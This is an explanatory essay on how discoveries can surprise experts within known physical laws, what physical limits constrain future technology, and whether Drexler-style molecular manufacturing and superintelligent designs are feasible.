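Another school thinks that electrons can pair even if they only repel each other, provided the pairs take a suitable shape. Theorists understand well how this works when the repulsion is weak, but in cuprates it is strong.

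Philip Anderson, who wrote *More Is Different*, favoured a third explanation, called superexchange. This quantum effect lowers the energy of neighbouring electrons when their magnetism points in opposite directions. The effect is stronger when moving an electron between a copper atom and an oxygen atom takes less energy. In 2022 Shane O'Mahony and colleagues tested the idea on a cuprate whose crystal structure has a natural wave that repeats every 2.6 nanometres. The energy needed to move an electron between the two atoms varies slightly along the wave. They measured this energy and the density of electron pairs, and found that the density was lower where the energy was higher, by about as much as a computer model had predicted.

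That is good evidence for superexchange, but Bathinda doesn't think it settles the matter. In cuprates with many electrons removed, part of the resistance above the critical temperature rises in direct proportion to temperature. The critical temperature is higher when that part is larger, and this also holds in several other families of superconductor. Neither superexchange nor pure repulsion yet explains this relationship.

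Other recent work also suggests that the question is open. *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?* (2026) used language models to score 5,446 papers on high-temperature superconductors against nine proposed mechanisms, and the average paper gave some support to almost two of them. *Roadmap on Nanoscale Superconductivity for Quantum Technologies* (2026) says the cuprate mechanism is still debated, but expresses hope that simple patterns in the measurements are finally revealing it.

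Experimenters have made progress without a theory. The record temperature for superconductivity at normal pressure stood at 133 K for three decades. In March 2026, Deng, Habamahoro and colleagues reported raising it to 151 K, or −122 °C (*Ambient-pressure 151-K superconductivity*). They squeezed a mercury-based cuprate very hard, cooled it, and then released the pressure so suddenly that it kept its improved structure (American Ceramic Society, *Surprising discoveries*, 2026). The structure isn't permanent, but it lasts at least about three days at 77 K (Dumé, *Pressure quench increases superconducting transition temperature*, 2026).

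Useful products came slowly. In 1987 people talked about a revolution, but thirty years later Physics World's *Temperatures rising* judged that the field had "not exploded with applications", though it had improved steadily. Cuprates are brittle ceramics, and engineers needed decades to turn them into long, flexible tape. In 2021 a team from MIT and Commonwealth Fusion Systems used this kind of tape to build a large fusion research magnet that reached 20 tesla, several times as strong as the magnet in a hospital scanner.

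### Castle Bravo

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* says that scientists predicted 6 to 7 megatons and got 15. (A megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT.) Other accounts put the prediction at 5 or 6 megatons, so the bomb was between two and three times as powerful as expected. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

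The bomb used a solid fuel, lithium deuteride. When a neutron hits lithium-6, the lighter of the two natural kinds of lithium, it makes tritium, which fuses readily with the fuel's deuterium, another heavy form of hydrogen. Only about 40% of Bravo's lithium was lithium-6. The rest was mostly lithium-7, and according to the usual story, the designers treated it as inert because they overlooked that a very fast neutron can also break tritium out of lithium-7, leaving a neutron free to cause further reactions. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* attributes the error to the lithium fuel, as many histories do.

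This explanation is probably wrong. Bates and Chadwick, who work at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, call it false in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* (2024). If it were true, it would be a very good example of a surprise within known laws, because a single neglected reaction would have more than doubled the size of an explosion.

They agree that physicists knew little about the reaction at the time. One of the first papers on it came out on the day of the test and estimated its strength at about a seventh of the modern value, partly because the paper covered only one of the ways the reaction can happen. By July, Los Alamos had worked out a figure within 10% of today's, mostly from data it already had. But when Los Alamos scientists simulated Bravo with modern codes, they found that the lithium-7 added little to the yield. They asked Livermore,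 the other American nuclear weapons design laboratory, to check with its own codes, and it got similar results.

Outsiders can't repeat these calculations, but agreement between two laboratories is much better evidence than a story that historians have copied from one another. Bates and Chadwick suspect some other fault in the original calculations, perhaps in how materials behave under extreme pressure. Few records survive, and they think the real reason may never be known.

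Nobody has suggested that Bravo involved an unknown law, and it produced no new kind of effect. The designers wanted a hydrogen bomb that an aircraft could carry, and they got one, but the explosion was much bigger than they had planned. That is a problem for the idea that you can defend yourself with a good list of possible effects. Fallout was already on the list, and the Americans had declared a danger zone around the atoll, but the Japanese boat was outside it.

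### Circuits that nobody designed

The story of the improvised radio in Yudkowsky's tic-tac-toe example comes from a line of experiments at the University of Sussex. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes the first experiment.

Adrian Thompson used a chip containing a grid of small logic cells that a computer can rewire. He gave an evolutionary program a corner of the chip, 10 cells by 10, and had it evolve a circuit to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, giving 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. The task is easy with a clock to time the waves, but he didn't provide one. Each cell responded within a few nanoseconds, and the waves lasted about a hundred thousand times longer. "Many people thought this would not be possible," he wrote.

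The program began with 50 random wiring patterns, each a string of 1,800 ones and zeros. It loaded each pattern onto the real chip, played it the tones for five seconds and gave it a score. Then it bred a new set of 50, mostly from the patterns with higher scores, by mixing pairs of patterns and flipping a few digits at random. The best of the original 50 put out a steady 5 volts whichever tone it received. By generation 650 the best circuit was reacting differently to the two tones, and by about generation 4,100 it was perfect. The whole run took two to three weeks, while Thompson worked on something else.

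The finished circuit needed only 32 of the 100 cells. Some of these had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well if Thompson froze them. They must have influenced their neighbours some other way, perhaps through the power supply or stray electromagnetic fields. The circuit worked perfectly over the ten-degree temperature range it had evolved in, but began to make errors when he put a light bulb next to the chip or opened the windows on a cool evening. When he moved the circuit to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, and it took another 100 generations of evolution to recover.

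Nobody has fully explained how the circuit kept time. Later tests showed that it was completely inactive during each pulse, yet within 200 nanoseconds of the pulse's end it had registered how long the pulse had been. The circuit didn't work in simulation or when rebuilt from separate chips. The best guess is that a tiny amount of charge slowly built up or leaked away somewhere on the chip. That would be ordinary electrical behavior, though the chip's designers had no reason to look for it there.

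Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* describes an attempt, a few years later, to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady wave of its own, from ten transistors and no added capacitors. Ten of the twenty runs succeeded, coming within 1% of the 25 kHz target. But some circuits that didn't oscillate properly picked up radio waves from nearby computers and amplified them. These circuits scored well because the signals stayed steady for the few thousandths of a second that each measurement lasted.

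The evolved radio used metal tracks on the circuit board, connected to an open switch, as its aerial. Some circuits were so sensitive that their output voltage rose when a person's hand came near. Others relied on laboratory equipment that wasn't meant to be part of them. Some oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench, and in an earlier experiment, circuits worked only while attached to the oscilloscope measuring them.

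Any radio engineer could have explained the aerial afterwards. A simulation could not have found it, because the experimenters would have had to include radio waves in it, and they didn't know that radio waves mattered. Bird and Layzell knew of only one earlier device that had developed a new sensor by itself. In 1958 the British cyberneticist Gordon Pask grew metal threads by passing currents through a solution of metal salts, and rewarded the threads with more current until they responded to sound.

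Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* reports that evolved hardware still has no mainstream use. The cases of the light bulb and the soldering iron suggest this may be because manufacturers want a circuit that works on every copy of a chip, in any room. Manufacturers do use the small differences between chips, which spoiled Thompson's circuit when he moved it to another chip, as a fingerprint to identify individual chips.

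### CRISPR

In 1987 Yoshizumi Ishino and colleagues in Osaka noticed a short sequence that occurred several times in the DNA next to a gene in the bacterium *E. coli*, with different DNA between the repeats. They said they didn't know what it was for. Biologists later named such sequences CRISPR.

In 2003 the Spanish microbiologist Francisco Mojica realised that some of the DNA between the repeats matched viruses that attack bacteria. He guessed that bacteria were keeping a record of past infections, as our immune systems do. Several journals rejected his paper before one published it in 2005. Two years later, scientists at the food company Danisco, which wanted to protect its yogurt cultures from viruses, showed by experiment that he was right.

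The bacterium copies each stored piece of virus into RNA, a close relative of DNA. A protein carries the RNA and cuts any DNA whose letters pair with it, following the pairing rules that James Watson and Francis Crick published in 1953. In 2012 Emmanuelle Charpentier, Jennifer Doudna and colleagues showed that they could write the RNA themselves and so choose where one of these proteins, Cas9, would cut. About 20 letters of the RNA determine the location. There are about a trillion (4²⁰) sequences of that length, and the human genome has about three billion letters, so 20 letters are usually enough to pick out a single place. Within months, other teams were editing human cells, and in November 2023 Britain approved the first treatment based on CRISPR, for two inherited blood diseases.

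CRISPR, a bacterial immune system with a memory, relies on familiar chemistry, but almost no one suspected that it existed. Biologists had already been cutting DNA at chosen places since the 1990s, but they had to engineer a new protein for every target, which could take months. With CRISPR they only had to order a new piece of RNA.

### LK-99

In July 2023 a group in South Korea said it had made the first superconductor that worked at room temperature and normal pressure. The material, called LK-99, was a lead mineral with some of its lead replaced by copper. The group reported that its resistance dropped sharply to zero at about 378 K, which is hotter than boiling water, and a video showed a fragment partly floating above a magnet.

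No known law forbids such a material, and without an agreed theory of the cuprates, nobody could rule it out by calculation. In some early calculations, copper gave the mineral electronic states of a kind that can favour superconductivity, which made the material look promising. The only way to find out was to make some. The recipe was simple and the ingredients were cheap, so laboratories around the world tried immediately.

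Within weeks of the claim that LK-99 superconducts at room temperature, *Absence of superconductivity in LK-99 at ambient conditions* (2023) found that a purer sample didn't. But a failed replication doesn't explain what the original group saw, and that group could always say that someone else had made the material badly.

The explanation turned out to be an impurity, copper sulfide, which the recipe also produces and whose crystal structure changes at around 400 K. *First order transition in Pb10-xCux(PO4)6O containing Cu2S* (2023) mixed copper sulfide with LK-99 and found the same sharp drop in resistance at the reported temperature, but the resistance didn't fall to zero. *Replication and study of anomalies in LK-99* (2023) then did the most convincing test. It followed the published recipe closely, reproduced the odd electrical and magnetic results, and found similar effects in pure copper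 sulfide. LK-99 made without copper sulfide showed none of these effects and was an insulator, with more than ten thousand trillion times the resistivity of copper.

In January 2024, *Structure and lattice excitations of the copper substituted lead oxyapatite* (2024) described the original superconductivity claim as probably a misidentified change in an impurity. A full explanation had taken about four months from the announcement, much less time than physicists have spent on the real superconductors.

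### Cold fusion

In March 1989 the chemists Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann announced at the University of Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar. They had passed a current through heavy water, which contains deuterium in place of ordinary hydrogen, using a palladium electrode. Palladium absorbs large amounts of deuterium. They said the jar gave off more heat than chemistry could account for.

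Known physics gave much stronger reasons to doubt this claim than to doubt LK-99. Two deuterium nuclei repel each other and normally have to collide at high speed to fuse. Physicists calculated that the pair in an ordinary deuterium molecule would take about 10⁵⁶ years to fuse, and the nuclei are even further apart in palladium. When deuterium does fuse, about half of the reactions release a neutron. Fusion that produced one watt of heat would therefore also release around a trillion neutrons a second, enough to kill anyone who stood beside the jar for an hour, but Pons and Fleischmann were in good health.

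Believers in cold fusion had to suppose that palladium makes fusion enormously faster and changes what it produces. Most attempts to copy the experiment failed, and a US government panel found the evidence unconvincing in 1989. A second government review reached much the same conclusion in 2004. Google later funded a new attempt by about thirty researchers. In 2019 they reported finding no sign of the effect after several years of careful experiments.

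Curtis Berlinguette, who led that team, later asked the more modest question of whether electrochemistry can speed up fusion that is already happening. In the apparatus described in University of British Columbia's *Researchers use electrochemistry to boost nuclear fusion rates* (2025), a plasma on one side of a palladium target supplies fast deuterium ions. An electrochemical cell on the other side pushes extra deuterium into the target, so the ions have more to hit. *Electrochemically-enhanced nuclear fusion of deuterium* reports a 15% increase in the fusion rate, with an uncertainty of 2%.

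This is a real effect of chemistry on a nuclear reaction, but it doesn't contradict the rule that chemical energies are far too small to rearrange a nucleus. An accelerator gives the ions their speed, and the chemistry only packs the fuel more tightly. According to Nature Asia (2025), the device gives out about a billionth of a watt for every 15 watts it uses, and Physics World's *Electrochemical loading boosts deuterium fusion in a palladium target* (2025) describes it as unlikely to lead to a new source of energy.

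Others are looking for uses that don't need surplus energy. Berkeley Lab (2026) is offering a method in which particles from a radioactive source set off fusion in a metal full of deuterium. The metal's electrons partly shield the nuclei's charges, so the nuclei repel each other less. The laboratory presents this as a cheap radiation source that users can turn off.

In 1956, physicists in California saw nuclei fuse without heat. If a muon takes the place of an electron in a hydrogen molecule, it pulls the nuclei about two hundred times closer together, and they fuse almost immediately. One muon can do this for around 150 pairs of nuclei at best, which releases less energy than it takes to make the muon.

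### What the cases have in common

| Case | What was new | Explanation | Use | Expert opinion beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuprates | Superconductivity at much higher temperatures | None agreed after 40 years | Large, very strong magnets after about 35 years | Oxides yes, such temperatures mostly no |
| Castle Bravo | A bigger explosion | Uncertain after 72 years | Almost at once | Not at that size |
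| Thompson's circuit | Timing without a clock | Partial | None in the mainstream | Many said it was impossible |
| The evolved radio | A radio made from parts meant for something else | Soon after | None | Nobody had asked |
| CRISPR | An easier way to cut DNA, and an unknown immune system | 20 years | Laboratory tool after 25 years, medicine after 36 | Nobody had asked |

In all five cases, the capability was a larger, cheaper or stranger version of something people could already do. The mechanism was sometimes much newer, as it was for CRISPR and may turn out to be for the cuprates. Known laws have also produced new kinds of effect, including the fractional quantum Hall effect, which has no everyday use so far, and arguably nuclear fission.

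How soon a discovery was put to use depended mostly on whether anyone was ready to use it. Castle Bravo's designers already had a weapons programme that could use theirs. Cuprate superconductors needed a new way of making wire, and few people studied CRISPR for its first two decades. Understanding the discovery mattered less than you might expect, since engineers are building magnets from cuprates even though theorists can't explain why they superconduct.

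Experts rarely said beforehand that these things were impossible. Thompson's circuit is the clearest exception. More often the question hadn't occurred to anyone, so a survey of what experts considered impossible in 1985 would not have included bacterial immune systems.

This table is a poor basis for a forecast because **remembered cases are a biased sample**. People remember surprises that worked, hurt someone or make a good story, and the wrong explanation of Bravo lasted for decades partly because it was a good story. Nobody keeps a list of the oxides that behaved as expected, and most false alarms never become as famous as LK-99, so real discoveries look more common than they are. The table is also biased in the other direction, because it leaves out effects that nobody has noticed, and those may be the strangest ones.

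A fairer sample would include everything people tried, whether or not the result surprised them. Of the examples here, the oscillator experiment comes closest to that. Ten of its twenty runs produced what the experimenters had asked for, and some of the other circuits had become radios.

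## What can known laws tell us about technology not yet built?

Known laws set *upper limits* on every machine, including those nobody has thought of. Adrian Thompson couldn't have predicted the circuit that evolved on his chip, for example, but he could have predicted that it wouldn't give out more energy than it took in. Known laws can also set *lower limits*, when a careful calculation or a living thing shows that some machine could do at least a certain amount. The best possible technology falls somewhere between these limits.

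### How far are today's machines from the upper limits?

| Quantity | Upper limit | Today, roughly | Room left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy from a kilogram of fuel | 9 × 10¹⁶ joules | 8 × 10¹³ joules (uranium, if every nucleus splits) | 1,100 times |
| Efficiency of a heat engine running at 1,600 °C | 84% | 64% | 1.3 times |
| Heat an air conditioner moves per unit of electricity, on a 35 °C day | 30 units | 4 units | 7 times |
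| Speed of a signal | 300,000 km per second | The same, by radio | None |
| Speed of a spacecraft | 300,000 km per second | 192 km per second | 1,600 times |
| Energy to erase one bit at room temperature | 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules | 10⁻¹⁶ joules | 30,000 times |
| Pull a material can bear | 10¹¹ pascals | 7 × 10⁹ pascals (carbon fibre) | 14 times |
| Forecasts of day-to-day weather | About two weeks | About ten days | 1.4 times |

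Einstein's E = mc² gives the maximum energy any fuel can contain. Burning petrol releases about half a billionth of that, because chemical reactions involve only a few electronvolts per atom. For the same reason, no chemical explosive will ever release a thousand times as much energy as the same weight of TNT.

Carnot's limit on a heat engine's efficiency is 1 − T_cold/T_hot, with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. The figure in the table is for a gas-fired power station that gives off its waste heat at 20 °C. Better engineering won't get 50% more electricity from a turbine running at the same temperatures. But the limit covers only machines that turn heat into work. A fuel cell makes electricity from fuel without burning it, so Carnot's formula doesn't apply, although energy conservation still does.

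Air conditioners have more room for improvement. The most heat one can move is T_cold/(T_hot − T_cold) times the work you put in, with temperatures in kelvin. For a room at 25 °C when it is 35 °C outside, that is about 30 times the work. A real machine can't quite reach this limit, because heat flows through its coils only if the indoor coil is colder than the room and the outdoor coil is hotter than the air outside.

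The speed of light matters most for large machines. A signal takes at least 0.04 seconds to cross a distance equal to the Earth's diameter, and an ordinary computer chip runs through about 130 million cycles in that time. A superintelligence spread over the whole planet would have to let its parts make many decisions on their own.

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out the least heat a computer must release when it erases a bit. Erasing a bit turns two possible states into one, and the disorder it loses must pass to the surroundings as heat. The minimum is kT ln 2, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. Switching a transistor in a modern chip, along with the wire attached to it, uses tens of thousands of times as much energy. Like Carnot's limit, this one can be avoided. A computer that never erased anything could in principle use less energy per step, though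 nobody has built a practical one.

You can estimate a material's maximum strength from the strength of a single bond. A bond between two carbon atoms breaks under a pull of roughly 5 billionths of a newton, and about 18 bonds cross each square nanometre of diamond along its weakest plane. Multiplying the two gives about 9 × 10¹⁰ pascals. Tiny flawless flakes of graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, have withstood slightly more stress. Large pieces of any material contain flaws and break there.

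### Chaos as a limit on prediction

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that some predictions would be impossible even for a mind with unlimited memory and computing power. In a *chaotic* system, small errors grow exponentially. If your measurement is off by ε at the start, and you can tolerate an error of Δ, you can predict for a time

T = τ ln(Δ/ε)

where τ measures how slowly errors grow. The logarithm means that much better measurements make surprisingly little difference.

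Suppose an error in the position of a pinball grows fivefold with every bounce. If you know the position to a hundredth of a millimetre, your prediction will be off by more than a centimetre after five bounces. If you know it to the width of an atom, which is a hundred thousand times more precise, you can predict about seven more bounces before the error grows that large. You can't keep improving the measurement forever, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle prevents anyone from knowing both a particle's position and its momentum exactly at the same time.

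Heninger and Johnson say that after about ten days, historical averages predict the weather better than simulations do. Meteorologists usually put the ultimate limit on forecasting day-to-day weather at about two weeks, although some experiments with AI forecasting models suggest that it could be longer. Either way, no superintelligence will predict whether it will rain in Paris on a particular afternoon next year.

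Being unable to predict some things limits planning less than you might expect, because an agent can choose plans that don't depend on those predictions. LessWrong commenters on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* pointed out that humans deal with weather mostly by building things that work in any weather, and that a good pinball player keeps the ball out of places where it bounces unpredictably.

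Some people have argued that chaos makes a system easier to steer, since a tiny push can have a large effect later. That is true if you can predict the effect of the push and keep correcting for errors. In the 1980s NASA sent an old spacecraft to a comet using very little fuel, because small changes to its path near the Moon made large differences later. NASA had to make several of these changes, since a single push at the beginning wouldn't have worked.

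Heninger and Johnson also suggest that chaos in the brain might make people harder to manipulate. Single neurons can behave chaotically, but nobody knows whether the brain as a whole magnifies atomic-scale uncertainty into differences in behavior. Even if it does, this offers little protection, because con artists already manipulate people without predicting exactly what their victims will say.

### Showing that a machine is possible before anyone can build it

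The engineer Eric Drexler uses the name *exploratory engineering* for working out from known laws what a future technology could do. Space travel is the best example. In 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published an equation for the speed a rocket can gain:

speed gained = exhaust speed × ln(mass at launch / mass when the fuel is gone)

Reaching orbit takes about 9.4 kilometres per second, including losses to gravity and air resistance. Burning hydrogen in oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres per second, so the rocket has to weigh about 8.5 times as much at launch as when it is empty, which is difficult but possible. The first liquid-fuelled rocket flew in 1926, and Sputnik reached orbit in 1957.

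An argument like this is most reliable when the design is easy to analyse and has wide safety margins. Such a design is often not worth building. Drexler, for example, analysed a computer made of sliding diamond rods because, in 1992, the behaviour of tiny rods was easier to calculate than that of tiny electronic circuits. If the rod computer would work well, the best possible computer must be at least as good.

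In a 1959 lecture, the physicist Richard Feynman estimated that all the books in the world contained about 10¹⁵ bits. At 100 atoms per bit, that information would fit in a cube a two-hundredth of an inch (0.13 millimetres) wide, the size of a barely visible speck of dust.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare Feynman's speck with a modern memory card in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence. By their figures, a two-terabyte card holds a fifty-seventh as much data as the speck and takes up a cube 0.6 millimetres wide, so it stores data about 6,000 times less densely. The real gap is probably much larger, because the chips in such a card are most of a centimetre across and 0.6 millimetres is probably only the thickness of the stack. The best flash memory chips hold nearly 30 billion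 bits per square millimetre, in layers with a total thickness of about 0.015 millimetres. That is around 25 million atoms per bit, or 250,000 times as many as Feynman allowed.

After 67 years of progress in electronics, engineers still haven't matched the storage density Feynman estimated was possible. He knew his estimate was safe because DNA already stores a bit in about fifty atoms.

If Anyone Builds It's *How smart could a superintelligence get?* applies the same method to thinking speed. Transistors can switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times a second. Even if imitating one firing took a thousand transistor operations in a row, a machine could go through the same steps at least 10,000 times as fast as a brain. This is a reasonable lower limit for the speed of each step, but it doesn't cover how many transistors the machine would need or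 how good its thoughts would be.

### What living cells prove

Living cells prove that tiny self-copying factories are possible. Some single-celled algae are a few thousandths of a millimetre wide, run on sunlight, and can copy themselves in less than a day. Inside them, machines called *ribosomes* read genetic instructions and join small molecules called amino acids into chains, which fold into proteins.

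Some proteins resemble machines. ATP synthase, which makes the molecule that cells use for energy, has a rotor that turns as protons flow through it. Kinesin carries cargo along fibres inside the cell, taking up to 200 steps a second.

A ribosome can make an enormous variety of proteins but nothing else. Cells have to make other materials indirectly, for example by using proteins to help lay down the minerals in bone. Cells therefore show that a microscopic factory can copy itself, but not that one can make computer chips or steel.

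### Drexler's proposal and Smalley's objections

Drexler's proposal goes well beyond biology. He wants to build things by *mechanosynthesis*, in which a machine brings reactive molecules together at a chosen place instead of letting them collide at random in a liquid. Large numbers of these machines would form a factory that might fit on a desk. They would join molecules into small parts and small parts into larger ones, and the factory could make more factories.

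GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, a 2015 overview, lists the performance Drexler calculated in his 1992 book *Nanosystems*. Each device in a factory would perform more than a million operations a second, and together the devices would assemble a one-kilogram object in under three hours. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, so if each operation placed one atom, the factory would need about 5 × 10¹⁵ devices. Its products could withstand a tensile stress of 5 × 10¹⁰ pascals, about half the limit that chemical bonds allow. Each logic gate in its computers would give off less than 10⁻²¹ joules per operation, below Landauer's limit at room temperature, so the gates would have to avoid erasing information.

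Richard Smalley, who had won a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, thought the central idea was impossible. In a 2001 article, he argued that controlling a reaction means controlling every atom near it, and that there isn't room for the tiny fingers needed to do this. He also argued that the fingers would be sticky, since an atom that bonded to one might not come off. Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, quotes his conclusion that putting every atom in its place "would require magic fingers". According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, he also wrote that self-copying mechanical robots of this size are "simply not possible in our world."

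Drexler answered Smalley in letters introduced by Baum (2003), in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. He said he had never proposed such fingers. The atoms in a molecule are already bonded to their neighbours, so a machine only has to bring the right molecules together in the right position. Enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in cells, do something similar without fingers.

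Smalley took up the comparison with enzymes, arguing that the ones we know work in water and so can't make anything that water would destroy. Biology has never produced silicon crystals or steel. He asked what chemistry Drexler's machines would use if they worked without water.

Drexler replied that his factories would contain no enzymes, and that controlling the position of molecules would prevent most unwanted reactions. In the last letter of the exchange, Smalley said that pushing two molecules together usually causes a reaction, but not the one you want. He expected the list of reactions that worked reliably to be "a very, very short list." Neither could point to an experiment that settled the matter.

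### What the experiments have shown

A computational physicist who writes as titotal (2023), in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, found about a dozen peer-reviewed papers on building diamond by mechanosynthesis, all theoretical. One simulated a tool for placing a pair of carbon atoms on diamond. In four out of five attempts, the carbon stuck to the tool when the researchers pulled it away, which is Smalley's sticky-finger problem. The only experimental team, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, gave up on diamond after ten months because it could hardly get a clear image of the surface.

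Since then, researchers at CBN Nano Technologies in Ottawa have made mechanosynthesis work on silicon. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, describe how they place two carbon atoms at a time:

1. They stand tall molecules on a surface, each with a pair of carbon atoms at the top under a protective iodine atom. These molecules are the tools.
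2. Above the tools they hold a flat silicon chip covered in hydrogen, and remove two hydrogen atoms from the place where they want the carbon.
3. They knock the iodine off one tool with a voltage, line it up below the gap in the hydrogen, and turn the voltage off.
4. They bring the chip and the tool together in steps about half the width of a hydrogen atom, until the carbon bonds to the silicon.
5. They pull the two apart. The tool's own bond to the carbon breaks, and the carbon stays on the chip.

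This worked in 184 of 197 attempts. They also arranged nine pairs of carbon atoms in an X, and made four-atom chains by adding a second pair to an existing one. The hardest operation they repeated, which completed two such chains side by side, succeeded in 27 of 32 attempts.

On bare silicon, the same tool sometimes pulled out a silicon atom instead of leaving its carbon behind. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, redesigned the tool to remove silicon atoms on purpose. They replaced the germanium atom that held the carbon pair with a carbon atom, which binds the pair more strongly, and shortened the tool's legs. The new tool removed a silicon atom in all 63 attempts at 4 kelvin and all 100 at 77 kelvin. In some cases a second silicon atom came loose and stayed on the surface, and they could then remove it.

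Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis* concludes that "fat" and "sticky" fingers have turned out to be design problems, not fundamental prohibitions. Biostasis is a cryonics publication, and people who want to revive frozen bodies have a reason to hope that Drexler was right. But its conclusion is fair on this point, because the Ottawa tools perform chosen reactions at chosen places without water or enzymes.

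Smalley's prediction of a short list has held up better. So far the Ottawa team can remove hydrogen, remove silicon and add pairs of carbon atoms. Each tool changes during the reaction, so the team then switches to a fresh one. The work also takes place in a near-perfect vacuum at very low temperatures. Physics World's *Electron beams rearrange atoms in a 3D crystal* (2026) reports another method, which moves columns of atoms inside a solid, but neither method amounts to a factory.

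Reliability is a serious obstacle when a process has many steps. If each step works 93% of the time, the chance that a thousand steps all work is less than one in 10²⁹. Even 163 successes in a row show only that the failure rate is probably below about one in fifty. A factory would have to find and repair its mistakes, as cells do when they copy DNA.

Nobody has shown that a factory of Drexler's kind is impossible, or that it would work as well as he calculated. According to GiveWell, the US National Academy of Sciences identified no specific flaw in his calculations in a review, but didn't think anyone could reliably predict the speed, error rate or efficiency of such a factory. Britain's Royal Society was more dismissive, although it seemed to be criticising an older idea, a machine that could build almost anything atom by atom.

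titotal and Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, compared their guesses in 2023. Kokotajlo gave an 80% chance that a self-copying diamond factory is possible in principle, while titotal gave 10% at most. They were much closer when they considered all materials. Kokotajlo gave 95% to a factory far more impressive and easier to program than ordinary life, and titotal gave more than 95% to something self-copying that is more impressive than bacteria, without knowing how much more. Most of their disagreement was about diamond and about how quickly a superintelligence could get there, which depends partly on how many experiments it would need.

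### How far is biology from the limits?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that cells set a very low lower bound on what technology can achieve, because evolution is a poor designer. It changes organisms a little at a time, and each change usually has to be useful by itself. If an improvement needs five genes together, and each is present in a tenth of the population, only one individual in 100,000 will have all five. Evolution also can't start from scratch. A nerve from a giraffe's brain to its throat goes down the neck and back up, about 15 feet in total, because it took a direct route in the giraffe's fishlike ancestors.

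If Anyone Builds It uses the red blood cell to illustrate how much room for improvement there might be. In 1998 Robert Freitas, now one of the Ottawa researchers, published a design for an artificial one, a diamond or sapphire tank a thousandth of a millimetre wide that holds oxygen at 1,000 times atmospheric pressure. He calculated that the walls could withstand 100 times that pressure, and that the tank would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of natural cells. With enough of them in your blood, you could hold your breath for about four hours. Nobody can build one, and If Anyone Builds It accepts that his exact design might fail, but it would be surprising if every possible design did.

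Chemists dislike how Yudkowsky often explains biology's weakness. He has said that van der Waals forces, which he compares to static cling, hold proteins together, and has contrasted proteins with "covalently bonded" alternatives. Covalent bonds, in which atoms share electrons, are the strong kind found in diamond. In *Why Yudkowsky is wrong about covalently bonded equivalents*, titotal objected that every link in a protein's chain is covalent. The folded chain keeps its shape mainly through hydrogen bonds, which are much weaker, though some proteins also have extra covalent links.

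Yudkowsky replied that a structure is only as strong as its weakest joints, so steel beams joined with sticky tape are as weak as the tape. A protein engineer in the discussion called the static-cling description "obviously incorrect as a matter of fact" but thought it was a good analogy for how proteins behave.

titotal is right about the chemistry, and Yudkowsky is right that stronger microscopic machinery is possible. But the strength of single bonds is a bad guide to how much better it would be. Diamond is extremely hard, yet it cracks easily, and bone resists cracking better than an ordinary diamond does. A physicist in the same discussion estimated that the best carbon composite would beat bone, tooth or spider silk by less than ten times, which is far less than the difference between a covalent bond and static cling.

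Weak bonds also let an enzyme hold a molecule while it reacts, then release it and be ready for the next one. The Ottawa tools have to break a strong bond every time.

*If Anyone Builds It* claims that machines of this kind could copy themselves using only sunlight and air, and cover the sky within days. Energy conservation doesn't rule this out. A layer of diamond a thousandth of a millimetre thick over the whole Earth would contain about 2 × 10¹² kilograms of carbon. Extracting that much carbon from carbon dioxide would take at least 6 × 10¹⁹ joules, about as much energy as sunlight delivers to the Earth's surface in 12 minutes.

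Other constraints are tighter. *Grey goo is unlikely* points out that a lack of iron often limits algae growth, and that very small machines can't keep one part much hotter than another. In water, a hot spot a thousandth of a millimetre wide cools in about 10 microseconds. A designer would have to avoid rare elements and any process that needs local melting. These constraints rule out some designs, but nobody has shown that they rule out all designs.

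### Would superhuman designs look alien?

The Effective Altruism Forum essay that predicts a superintelligence's inventions will look familiar takes much of its evidence from chess. In 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned the game without studying human play, then beat Stockfish, the leading chess program. It rediscovered openings that people had played for centuries, and experts could see the point of most of its moves. It lost 24 of 1,200 games against Stockfish, and by the essay's estimate a grandmaster would reliably beat it if it started without its queen. The essay predicts that a superintelligence asked for a fusion power station would start from known ways of confining hot plasma, and would do the work faster and better than people.

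Critics reply that chess is fairly simple, and that richer domains leave more room for surprise. A perfect player of tic-tac-toe never surprises anyone. Chess has about 10⁴⁴ possible positions and Go about 10¹⁷⁰, and computers have surprised Go players more than chess players. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that commentators took for a mistake. The program had calculated about a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play it. Within a few years, professionals were copying computers by invading corners early, which teachers used to discourage. The physical world is far richer than Go, so if the pattern continues, a superintelligence's designs would surprise us much more.

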